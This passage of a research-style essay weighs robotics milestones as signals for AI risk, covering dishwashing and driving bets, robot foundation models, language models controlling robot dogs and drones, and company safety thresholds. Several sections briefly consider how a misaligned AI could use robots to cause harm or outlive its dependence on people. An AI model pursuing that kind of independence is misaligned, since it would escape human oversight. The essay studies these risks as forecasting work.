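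The most complete demonstration they found came from the company Figure. Its humanoid loaded and unloaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started the wash, but it did not handle forks or knives and had not shown that it could work in a new kitchen. It was roughly 40% slower than a person. A job that takes a person ten minutes would take the robot between 14 and 17 minutes, depending on how one reads that estimate. The bet allowed less than 12.

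Speed is therefore fairly close, but reliability may not be. In a four-minute video from January 2026, Figure's robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher with plastic dishes in 61 consecutive actions, closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands were full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts it took. If each action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that endangered a dish, about 6% of runs would include one. To get below 1%, the robot could make only about one such mistake in 6,000 actions.

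Later results do not close that gap. In September Figure reported that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*), but the tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, not washing dishes. In October the start-up Tau sent humanoids to clean a reporter's apartment for MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), but people at its headquarters were steering them remotely. Tau keeps the price low because it wants the video to train future robots. The bet's terms forbid movements programmed in advance but do not mention remote control, probably because its exclusion seemed obvious.

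Restaurants already use dishwashing robots. Restaurant workers spend hours every day cleaning hundreds of dishes, and Armstrong hopes its robot arms can take over the job (Wessling, 2025, *Armstrong Robotics wants to create general purpose kitchen robots, starting with dishwashing*). According to the company's announcement in Digital Media Net, *Armstrong Raises $12M to Bring General-Purpose Robots to Kitchens*, its machines in one large restaurant chain run 24 hours a day and wash over a million dishes a year, a combined rate of about 115 an hour. This is useful work, but a robot that handles the same plates in the same place all day avoids much of what makes a home difficult for robots.

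Past predictions about household robots also supported Barnett's doubts about dishes. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of them. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020. But these failed forecasts don't show what is holding robots back. One of Barnett's readers, who worked with robots, blamed hardware and thought the speed limit especially harsh. Benjie Holson, who designed the household tests for humanoids, had likewise assumed that turning a key would require a sense of force. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers, given enough demonstrations to learn from. If the same is true of washing dishes,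 robots could close the remaining gap faster than the history suggests.

#### Driving

Tesla publishes collision rates for cars that drive themselves while a person supervises. Those rates leave out mistakes that the supervisor caught, which count under the bet. Tesla does not appear to have published a figure that includes them, so this event remains unconfirmed under the bet's terms.

The progress that is easiest to check comes from Waymo, which the bet did not mention. One reader had asked to widen the item to any self-driving service, naming Waymo and Aurora, but the wording stayed the same. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that, in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

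This would not settle the item even if the bet had named Waymo instead of Tesla. A limit of one major mistake per 100,000 miles would allow about 2,700 over 270 million miles. Those mistakes would include getting stranded or grossly breaking traffic laws without hurting anybody, which injury statistics don't count. Waymo also operates in chosen areas, whereas the bet required a car that could go almost anywhere in the country.

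In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Even so, Waymo's injury record makes "good self-driving cars", the phrase in Barnett's remark about being baffled, a fair description of its service.

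Driving has therefore moved well ahead of dishwashing, although both are physical tasks. Rivière and Denain attribute this to the larger margin for error in moving around than in handling things. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

### Coffee and a model Ferrari

Other tests of general AI also include a physical task, but they give it very different weight. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should walk into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, which would require it to find the coffee, water and a mug, and work out how to use the coffee maker. This chore is the whole test, so an AI that could prove any theorem would fail without a capable body.

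Robots still struggle with parts of the task. *SLA* (2026) tested one robot model in a simulated kitchen, with 150 attempts at each job. The model succeeded in 25.3% of attempts at setting up a mug at the coffee machine and 61.3% at serving it, compared with 97.3% at closing a drawer. Training physical robots can be tedious. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who may spend eight hours a day steering a robot as it repeatedly pours a cup of coffee.

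Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question about when somebody will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system must pass a long conversational test, score well on the MMLU and APPS benchmarks, and assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. One successful demonstration of the assembly is enough, which makes it much easier to prove than the dish item. But the question can't resolve until one system meets every condition. If assembly is the last condition to be met, a forecast for "general AI" on this question is effectively a forecast about robotic assembly, and AI could transform science years before the question resolves.

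The psychologist Gary Marcus avoided this in a bet he offered Elon Musk a few weeks after Barnett's. AI would have to pass at least three of five tests (Marcus 2022). One test, which extended Wozniak's idea, was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, but AI could pass three others without learning to cook. Barnett and Besiroglu's list could also be met without the physical events, so they lost even though neither event had clearly happened.

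### What the missing robot said about reasoning

Someone who began watching only for a dish robot in 2022 would have seen little cause for alarm over the next four years, even though AI went from failing most school competition problems to scoring full marks at the olympiad in that time. The robotics worker who doubted the dish robot also predicted that AI would not pass MMLU, MATH, APPS or the olympiad by 2030. The olympiad prediction failed in a little over three years, though the one about dishes still looks reasonable.

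The absence of such a robot was weak evidence that progress in AI reasoning was slow, because it was likely whether that progress was slow or fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of having no such robot by 2026 was 95% if progress in reasoning was slow and 85% if it was fast. Someone who started with even odds would then put the chance of slow progress at only about 53%. A robot that passed would have been more informative, at least about progress in robotics.

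This is weaker evidence against Barnett's underlying view of AGI than against his list. After conceding, he distinguished between AI that does very well in college exams, which he had come to expect by about 2025, and AI that radically transforms human life, for which his middle estimate was 2047. Both estimates are compatible with people still unloading the dishwasher in the years between. But he had already written in *Updating my AI timelines*, in December 2022, that AI could probably become dangerous well before it could push world economic growth above 30% a year. If so, the lack of a dish robot may be a reason to expect people to keep their physical jobs for a while, but it is weak evidence that AI will stay safe in the meantime.

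## Robots that handle unfamiliar objects

The third milestone is broader than the dish item in the 2022 bet, which a machine could satisfy while being useless for every other job in the house. It requires a robot to do many kinds of manual work in places it has never seen, with objects that nobody prepared for it. *π0.5* (2025), which introduced a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, calls this a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. Roboticists use "transfer" to mean a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in a new place. For example, a robot that has learned to tidy one bedroom shows transfer if it can tidy the neighbour's.

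A robot's ability to apply its skills to unfamiliar objects and places matters for AI risk because the work that keeps an AI running is spread across many sites and varies from job to job. A robot that works only at the bench where it learned its job could not replace an electrician who opens an old cabinet and finds it wired incorrectly.

### How robot models work

Most of the recent progress comes from robot foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The usual kind is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence built one.

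The researchers started with a version of Google's Gemma 3 that has 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Gemma 3 is a vision-language model, a network that has learned from pictures and text how the two relate, so it can tell a mug from a bowl before it has controlled any robot.

The next stage uses recordings, many of them of robots that people steered through a task. Each moment in a recording pairs what the robot's cameras and joint sensors recorded with the movement that came next. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert, learns to produce that movement. Training raises the average of log π(a | o, C), where π is the probability the model gives to the short run of movements the robot actually made next (*a*), given the recent images and joint positions (*o*) and the instruction (*C*).

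For a difficult task, developers usually then fine-tune the model by training it further on recordings of that task alone. A few hours of recordings may be enough.

As the robot works, the model outputs a batch of commands for its joints or grippers, covering a short stretch of time. The robot carries out some of them, takes new pictures and receives the next batch. If a cup slides, the new pictures show where it went, and the next commands can adjust.

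Recordings of the same task often show different methods. Two people may fold a shirt differently, and a model that learns a blend of both methods will fold it badly. To address this, Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The model could then learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them, because in use it is asked for a fast, top-quality attempt with no mistakes. A second model can also give it a picture of how the scene should look a few moments later. The picture can show how to grip a fridge handle, which the words "open the fridge door" leave out.

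Among other companies, 1X derives robot movements from a model that generates video, while Skild AI trains in simulation across many robot bodies, according to Rivière and Denain. All these companies expect broad initial training to work better than starting from scratch on each task, and the evidence so far supports them. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned general model with models trained on single tasks. In 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the general model did as well or better on nearly every task.

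### What robots could do in February 2026

Rivière and Denain rated the best robot they could find for each task, whatever its shape, on a five-grade scale. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most arms in car factories because those repeat a fixed script.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
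| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
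| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially, to the standard it requires | Picking varied warehouse items; inspecting things underwater |

Warehouse picking is the only handling task in the top grade. Amazon's Vulcan arm moves anything from hardback books to bags of Skittles at close to human speed, and calls a person on the rare occasions it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%. Vulcan meets only half of the milestone because, although it handles a great variety of objects, it hardly moves and works in an area that Amazon designed around it and keeps free of people.

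An hour of unedited video shows one of Figure's humanoids sorting parcels. It turned them so that a scanner could read their barcodes, with about 95% accuracy, but was roughly four times slower than an average worker. Longer hours can make up for much of a robot's slowness. A robot that is three times slower than a person but works 20 hours a day does almost as much as the person does in an eight-hour shift.

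Laundry results depend heavily on the garment. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, and its robot took about 20 times as long as a person with an inside-out T-shirt. DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed inspection. Towels vary little, so the more relevant result for this milestone is that a Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home.

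Cables are harder for robots to connect. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector without failure, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. But the sockets on those packs are in the open, and no robot had tried to connect the cables inside a cramped PC case and then boot the computer.

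Furniture assembly is the furthest behind. The test requires a robot to build an IKEA dressing table, or something comparable, in no more than four times as long as a person needs, without having trained on that furniture model. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position while a human did all the screwing. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles attached.

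Long jobs are hard partly because small chances of error compound. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will finish a 50-step job only 61% of the time. At 99.9%, it will finish 95% of the time. This calculation assumes that each mistake is obvious and ends the job at once, but *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early error may go unnoticed until a later step exposes it. For example, a shelf with a loose screw may look finished until somebody puts books on it.

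### The Robot Olympics and later results

Companies usually choose the tasks in their own demonstrations, so results on tasks someone else chose are stronger evidence of what a robot can do. Benjie Holson created one such set of household tests, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five events. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robot completed the gold task in three events, including unlocking a door with a key and washing a greasy pan, and the silver task in the other two. The company had fine-tuned its model on the tasks, with under nine hours of data for most of them.

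"Managed" means that the robot succeeded at least some of the time. On average, it succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Few people would accept that success rate in a household robot. Rivière and Denain also noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting and a different sock might be enough to make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to need about ten times as much data.

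The comparison with a model that lacked robot pretraining is more impressive than the medals. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks. The model failed at all of them and completed only 9% of a task on average. So a few hours of demonstrations were enough only for a model that had already learned from many other tasks, as we would expect if skills transferred from those tasks.

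The model π0.7, described by Ai and colleagues, appeared in April 2026. It folded T-shirts with a type of robot arm for which it had no laundry data, although it had learned folding on other robots. It also put a sweet potato in an air fryer, at first with a person coaching it through each step. The developers then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give those instructions, so that the robot could do the task without a person's help.

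Robots that need much less instruction appeared in the second half of the year. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August, covers ten simple tasks such as twisting the lid off a jar. After one demonstration and no further training, the model succeeded 59% of the time. Five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. According to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that. When they offered a dustpan instead, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

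The same article explains why a single demonstration can work. The demonstration shows the model which task to do, out of those it can nearly do already. It lasts between 3 and 12 seconds, which is far too short to teach a robot how to grasp. This is still useful, but a robot that needs an example is some way from one that can do useful work in an unfamiliar workshop without one.

In October, Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announced a model that the company says can control robots and perform tasks it was not trained on, as long as the robots have two arms with simple grippers. If that holds up outside the company's own tests, people who build a new robot will no longer need to collect data for it first. The most direct test of robots in unfamiliar places during these months is still Figure's trial in 30 homes, where its robots succeeded slightly more than half the time.

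These numbers come from different tasks, so they can't be plotted as a single trend. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots failing about 88% of household tasks, which is compatible with 59% on ten short tasks and 99% on towels. There is no common test because one would be expensive. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that somebody has to buy the robots and put everything back in place after each attempt. RoboArena, a shared scheme, relies on volunteers to compare models, but some teams that signed up often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

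Nothing published by late 2026 comes close to the full milestone. Forecasts for robots in the home, the hardest setting, have shortened but still vary. Holson has cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. François Candelon and Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years but to give general help at home only in 10 to 15. Asséo's caution about homes is notable because he helps to sell robots in Europe.

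### Bodies or brains

A robot might drop a sock because it has a poor hand or a poor controller, and the video looks much the same either way. Cotra and Lee disagree about which matters more. Cotra leans towards the controller and thinks software was also the main limit on driverless cars, whose wheels and brakes were good enough much earlier.

Epoch AI found that the largest manipulation models use about 1% as much computing power as frontier models, which seems to support her. It fitted one trend to the biggest robot models and another to the biggest models of any kind, then compared the two in August 2025. The estimate is generous to robotics because it counts all the computing that went into a robot model's language and vision parts. Training on robot tasks alone had reached only about 10^23 operations, compared with 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, the largest model in the comparison. Many of the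 strongest robot models come from laboratories that also train frontier models. Those laboratories could put more computing into robots, so presumably doing so would not help them much yet.

Robots mainly lack training data. According to Understanding AI, the largest open collection of recordings of robots performing tasks contains 3,500 hours. Companies have more in private. Generalist had over 500,000 hours by April 2026, and the model it trained on them raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%. One start-up cleaned New York apartments for free because it could sell the recordings from cameras in its cleaners' caps.

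Simulation helps robots less with using their hands than with walking. Figure taught a virtual robot to walk by trial and error, simulating years of practice in a few hours, and the physical robot could then walk too. But a virtual robot learning to hammer a nail may never hit it by moving at random, so it has no success to learn from. When researchers tried this in 2017, the robot learned only after they gave it points for partial progress, such as touching the hammer, and it then took 50 hours. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours. Simulators also get friction wrong, which matters a great deal when gripping a tool. A more recent project at the Allen Institute for AI used 94,200 simulated settings and produced a model that could put a real apple on a real plate, but its developers left out cloth, rope and food, and tasks such as pushing a plug into a socket.

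All this suggests that robots' software is the problem, but their hardware can also limit the data they collect. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes roughly this argument about touch. As Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, summarises it, robots lack the sensors to record the signals that guide a human hand. If so, another million hours of recordings would still leave out those signals. According to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand on the market is advertised as having 17 sensors and another as having 94. Robot hands are also weak. An average man can lift 20 kilograms or more with each hand, but the Shadow hand, sold as the most advanced of its kind, can carry 4 kilograms.

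Holson's tests are the best evidence against Brooks, because Physical Intelligence's robots turned keys and spread peanut butter without sensing force directly. Cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers, can show how the rubber fingertips bend or how far the knife sinks into the bread, and the robots can judge force from that. Vision replaced touch, much as laser sensors help driverless cars see without human eyes. This works only where the cameras can see, and when asked how a robot would find keys in a pocket, Holson said that nobody knows yet.

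The robot's hardware kept it from completing two of the gold tasks. It could not turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside, and it could not peel an orange without a metal tool. Neither failure had much to do with touch. A thinner gripper would probably solve the first problem. The robot did peel the orange with the tool, but Physical Intelligence didn't count that as a success because using a tool broke the rules.

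Lee's second objection is about durability. A human body lasts for decades and heals its own cuts, but he imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, sending it back to the factory. Such a robot might pass every test on Holson's list and still be useless for running a power station. Lee is less demanding about hands, because he thinks cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

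The two sides are partly answering different questions. Cotra's view fits the evidence on whether a robot can do a job at all, while Lee's applies to whether it can do that job every day at a bearable cost. A misaligned AI might need a robot to work only once to do harm, but to outlive people it would need robots that last or that other robots can repair.

### The teleoperation test

Teleoperation, in which a human controls a robot from a distance, is a simple way to test whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. If a skilled person can steer the robot through a job, its body is good enough for that job, so the software must be what stops the robot from doing it alone.

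If a person operating a robot remotely fails at a task, the robot's body may be inadequate, but the connection may also be to blame. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) notes that operators cannot feel what the robot touches, receive the picture late, and often see poorly, so they work slowly. Generalist avoids these problems by having people do the task with simple handheld grippers. Their success shows that two pinching fingers are enough for the task, but not that a robot's arm and motors are.

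Passing the test shows only that the robot's body can do the job once, at whatever speed the operator managed. It doesn't show whether parts such as the elbow motor will still work after three months. Whoever runs the test also chooses the job, and a company selling a robot has an incentive to avoid hard ones, such as peeling oranges.

Still, most robot training already includes this test, so there are more results than one might expect. As Holson describes it, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the model learns from the recordings. Any task learned this way is therefore one the robot's body has already been shown to be capable of. This means people could do the Olympics tasks with the same grippers the model used, while the model succeeded on 52% of attempts. Operators sometimes fail too, and a fair comparison would count their failures, but much of the remaining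 gap is probably due to software.

Ai and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They had expert operators fold T-shirts with the arm that was new to π0.7, and the model did as well as the experts did on their first attempts. The operators had hundreds of hours of experience steering robots, according to the news site ForkLog. On this one task, the software had caught up with skilled humans using the same arm. The experts would presumably have improved with practice, though, so the result doesn't show that software was no longer a limit.

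Commercial use gives similar evidence. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, with a person taking over in many of the unusual cases. On Physical Intelligence's website, a company that packs orders with its models reports less fatigue for its "remote intervention team", so people still have to step in. When a person can finish the job remotely with the same arms, the robot stopped because its software wasn't good enough. Tau's cleaning robots, which were steered remotely in a reporter's apartment, also suggest that software is the limit.

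Control software therefore seems to have been the main limit on robots' ability to tidy, fold and pack in 2026. It is unclear whether this also holds for work that requires feeling for things out of sight, considerable strength, or months of operation without maintenance, because nobody appears to have published a teleoperation test of such work that would settle the question.

### How quickly smarter AI could improve robots

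In many accounts of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster, excellent robots arrive soon afterwards. Inference Magazine objects that these accounts leave out which problems the AI would solve. An automated researcher can test a better language model entirely inside a computer, but to test a better robot model, it has to wait for a robot to try something. Failures are also more expensive, because they break things.

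According to Inference Magazine, even if the AI found the best possible learning method and a perfect simulator, it would then run into the limits of the hardware. Britain's research agency ARIA is funding attempts to overcome these limits, including an artificial skin that senses force and direction, synthetic muscles, and magnets that replace gearboxes. AI could suggest materials and layouts, but someone would still have to test whether the skin survives a month of hard use. Good suggestions would reduce the number of prototypes needed, but not to zero. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the physics a computer can predict, which Inference Magazine identifies as the crux.

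A reader objected that the AI could simply steer robots instead of doing research on them. People learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours, and the reader argued that if an AI couldn't do so at least as well, "that was not a true intelligence explosion". The reader added that steered robots are much more capable than autonomous ones, and recalled a video, probably over ten years old, of a steered robot cleaning a messy house.

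Large models are too slow to keep a humanoid robot upright, which takes hundreds or thousands of joint adjustments a second. When a person operates the robot, small programs on it make those adjustments while the person decides where the hands should go. An AI doing the operator's job would therefore need to react only about as fast as a person. Anthropic has found that newer language models are getting better at supervising robot models that handle the fine movements.

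Both arguments can be right if they are about different jobs. If a person can already do a job by steering a robot, a smart enough AI could take over that job as soon as the AI existed, without any factory having to change anything. For other jobs, the AI would have to wait for better robot hands, as Inference Magazine expects. Another reader thought there would be a substantial delay before machines could do without people, because even a superintelligence would need people to move materials while it built its first good robots.

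So far, better language models have done little for robots. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) explains that robot developers use small, older models to recognise objects and understand instructions. These already do the job well enough that replacing them with the newest model would add little. In the full essay on Substack, ameliakmichael describes how this could change abruptly. A much more capable model might build simulations that get friction right, or work out from ordinary videos which movements a robot would need. Either would make up for the lack of robot training data without years of collecting it, and anyone extrapolating from the present rate of progress would underestimate how fast robots improved.

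The essay also gives the best reason for doubt, which is that coding agents have transformed neighbouring fields but had not dramatically sped up robotics by August 2026. This may mean that nothing can replace hours of real-world practice. But Epoch AI's hundredfold gap in computing power becomes alarming if the shortage of data ever ends, because laboratories could then train much larger robot models with computers they already own.

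### What reaching it would show

A robot that could handle unfamiliar objects would, by itself, be little evidence of how well AI reasons. The language part of π0.7 is tiny compared with models that prove theorems, and there is no evidence that folding a stranger's laundry requires a larger one. How the developers achieved the result would matter more. If they had spent years collecting recordings, it would show that training on recordings works. If robots improved sharply within weeks of a new general model's release, with no new robot data, that would be strong evidence that the model can learn almost anything people can, which would matter much more than the improvement in robots.

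Robots that can handle unfamiliar objects would provide more evidence about what an AI could reach. This ability matters mainly for whether an AI could survive without people, and adds little to the danger of a drone attack. The immediate effect would depend on how many robots exist, which is a separate milestone.

As long as software is the limit, the improvement could arrive in an update that looks like any other, and people who watched only what robots do on their own would get little warning. A better test would put a robot in a building its developers had never visited and give it 50 jobs chosen by outsiders. The robot would try each job twice from the same starting point, once on its own and once with a skilled person steering it. If it finished 20 jobs on its own and 45 with the person steering, then at least 25 of the jobs it failed on its own would require only better software.

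## Language models that control robots, and company risk thresholds

The fourth milestone is a general AI model that can take over an unfamiliar machine and use it without having been trained for robots. Unlike the robot models in the previous section, it would not need companies to first collect recordings of robots at work, and it could use machines that people had already bought for other purposes.

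To take over a robot, a language model has to connect to the hardware, read its sensors, work out where the robot is, plan the job, and control the robot precisely enough to touch things without knocking them over. Language models have become very good at some of these skills and are still bad at others.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day warehouse experiment in which eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, tried to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly assigned four of them to a team that could use Claude and the other four to a team that could not. Both teams first steered their robot with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own program to steer it, and finally tried to make it find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the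 other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. This was harder than it sounds because there are several ways to do it and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of that advice, gave up on the easiest method, and was still stuck when the organisers gave it a hint. The team with Claude got further, but its robot could only find the ball and push it around, not bring it back. The experiment was very small, with two teams on one day. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably slowed them down more than it would slow most people.

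At that time Claude could not do the tasks alone, because it too got stuck connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tried again with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. Over three trials, the model averaged less than ten minutes for the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361.

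Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot into position behind the ball but pushed the ball clumsily. People with a handheld controller had fetched the ball after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did it automatically. The robot was therefore physically capable of the task, but Opus 4.7 did not correct quickly enough as the ball rolled off course.

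Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics between the two experiments. The improvement came with general progress, so someone who watched only robotics research would not have expected it. But the robot dog is a fairly easy unfamiliar machine to connect to, because people have written a lot about it online. A model that connects to it in minutes might need much longer with a valve controller whose only manual is a paper copy at a chemical plant.

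### A robot that passes the butter

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on practical jobs, used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The language model chose actions such as driving to a point on a map, taking a photo or sending a message, and existing software turned the wheels. This setup removed almost all the difficulty of movement.

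The robot had to find some delivered packages, work out which one contained butter, take it to a person and wait for them to pick it up. Each model controlling the robot had five attempts at each of six tasks. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%. Three people did the same tasks through a web page, with the same tools and no knowledge of the building, and averaged 95%.

The tasks left little else to get wrong, so the failures were mostly in spatial and social judgement. On one task, the person had moved from the place marked on the map, and no model noticed and asked where they had gone. On another, the models waited for the person to take the butter in only 10% of attempts, compared with 67% for the human operators. Grok 4 left for its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery. When a route had to be split into short drives, models picked points in a straight line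 towards the target, regardless of walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude Opus 4.1's 60% score on that task to luck, because its failed attempts happened to carry the robot around a corner.

Extra training for robotics did not help. Gemini ER 1.5, a version Google adapted for reasoning about physical space, averaged 27%. All these models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what models could do by the end of 2026.

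### Moving an arm, a leg or a drone

When a language model has to control the movement as well, its success depends heavily on how people connect it to the robot. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested twelve models on several simulated robots and on the same kind of robot dog. In one test, the model chose each movement of a simulated arm to do kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, and many others never succeeded.

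The language models did far better when a trained robot model proposed each movement and they could accept or change it. Even then, they did worse than the robot model by itself, because they changed movements that were already right. But on three new tasks that the robot model always failed, a substantial share of attempts succeeded with Mythos Preview's corrections.

Legged robots were harder to control. Language models are too slow to keep one upright, so the experimenters paused the simulation while the model worked. Even with unlimited time, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

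Berman and colleagues found that the main problem in navigation was keeping track of where the robot was. A compass reading helped more than depth maps or extra markings on the image. For the arm, the most useful tool was a cursor that the model could place on the camera image to get a description of what was there and its distance. It raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. No model completed a lap of an office corridor with the real robot dog. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until somebody stopped it.

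A test with drones is closer to serious harm than any of this. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* required a model to find a particular person in an office and follow them, as a surveillance drone might. The model wrote software for each of the task's five parts, and Andon Labs compared it with a baseline its staff had written with AI help. Of 15 models, Claude Fable 5 did best. In at least one of ten runs, it matched the baseline at locating the drone, planning a route, recognising the person and following them. It got only about halfway to the baseline at turning video into a map of the rooms. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the baseline software did, but it flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

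A task like this could go from impossible to routine quite suddenly, because the mapping is the last missing part. Testing the parts separately makes such a change easier to anticipate. The models' average run was also about six months behind their best run, so observers might have about that long between a first success and regular success. This estimate comes from a slow drone in a single office, and an attacker might not need regular success.

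Smaller models that anyone can download have a different weakness. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that they navigated well but failed to follow the required protocol or end the task correctly.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, researchers were connecting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to robots. Astra is a partial example of the case in the previous section, in which a general model's release improves robots without any new robot data.

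In *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra received camera images and chose where a robot's gripper should go next, while ordinary software worked out the joint angles. The system succeeded in 83.3% of attempts on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark where the best earlier system had reached 57.1%. It also succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with a real robot, on four tasks it had no practice in. The finished design includes a trained robot model that suggests movements for GPT-6 Astra to correct, so the benchmark score may not be due to the general model alone.

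Results on another benchmark were more mixed. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with three other leading models. Three of the four were almost perfect at following instructions such as picking up the block with a certain number on it. But on general manipulation, such as pouring, scooping and sorting, the four scored between 39 and 47 out of 100, while the leading models trained for robotics scored between 63 and 66. All four scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim.

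In separate trials, GPT-6 Astra put a round block into its hole but could not line up an Ethernet cable with its socket. On a real robot, it folded a towel once it had depth readings, but it could not finish folding a more complicated garment. It was also slow, taking an average of 32.5 minutes for each of ten simple picking tasks in simulation.

Connecting to a robot and understanding the request are therefore no longer the main obstacles, at least with well-documented machines. The remaining obstacles are judging positions precisely and knowing how to grip objects. Wu and colleagues found that in failed grasps the gripper missed by about as much as the model had misjudged the object's position, which suggests that the model reached accurately for the wrong place. Huang and colleagues attributed most manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how objects are used. GPT-6 Astra held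 a pot badly until the instructions told it how to use the handles, and then held it more steadily.

### Which capabilities trigger safeguards

Each of the three companies has a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required once a model has them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar role, because companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies revise their frameworks often, and the table uses the versions published in 2025.

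| Document | Capabilities or risks that trigger safeguards | Robots or physical action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating AI research | No threshold |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | No threshold |
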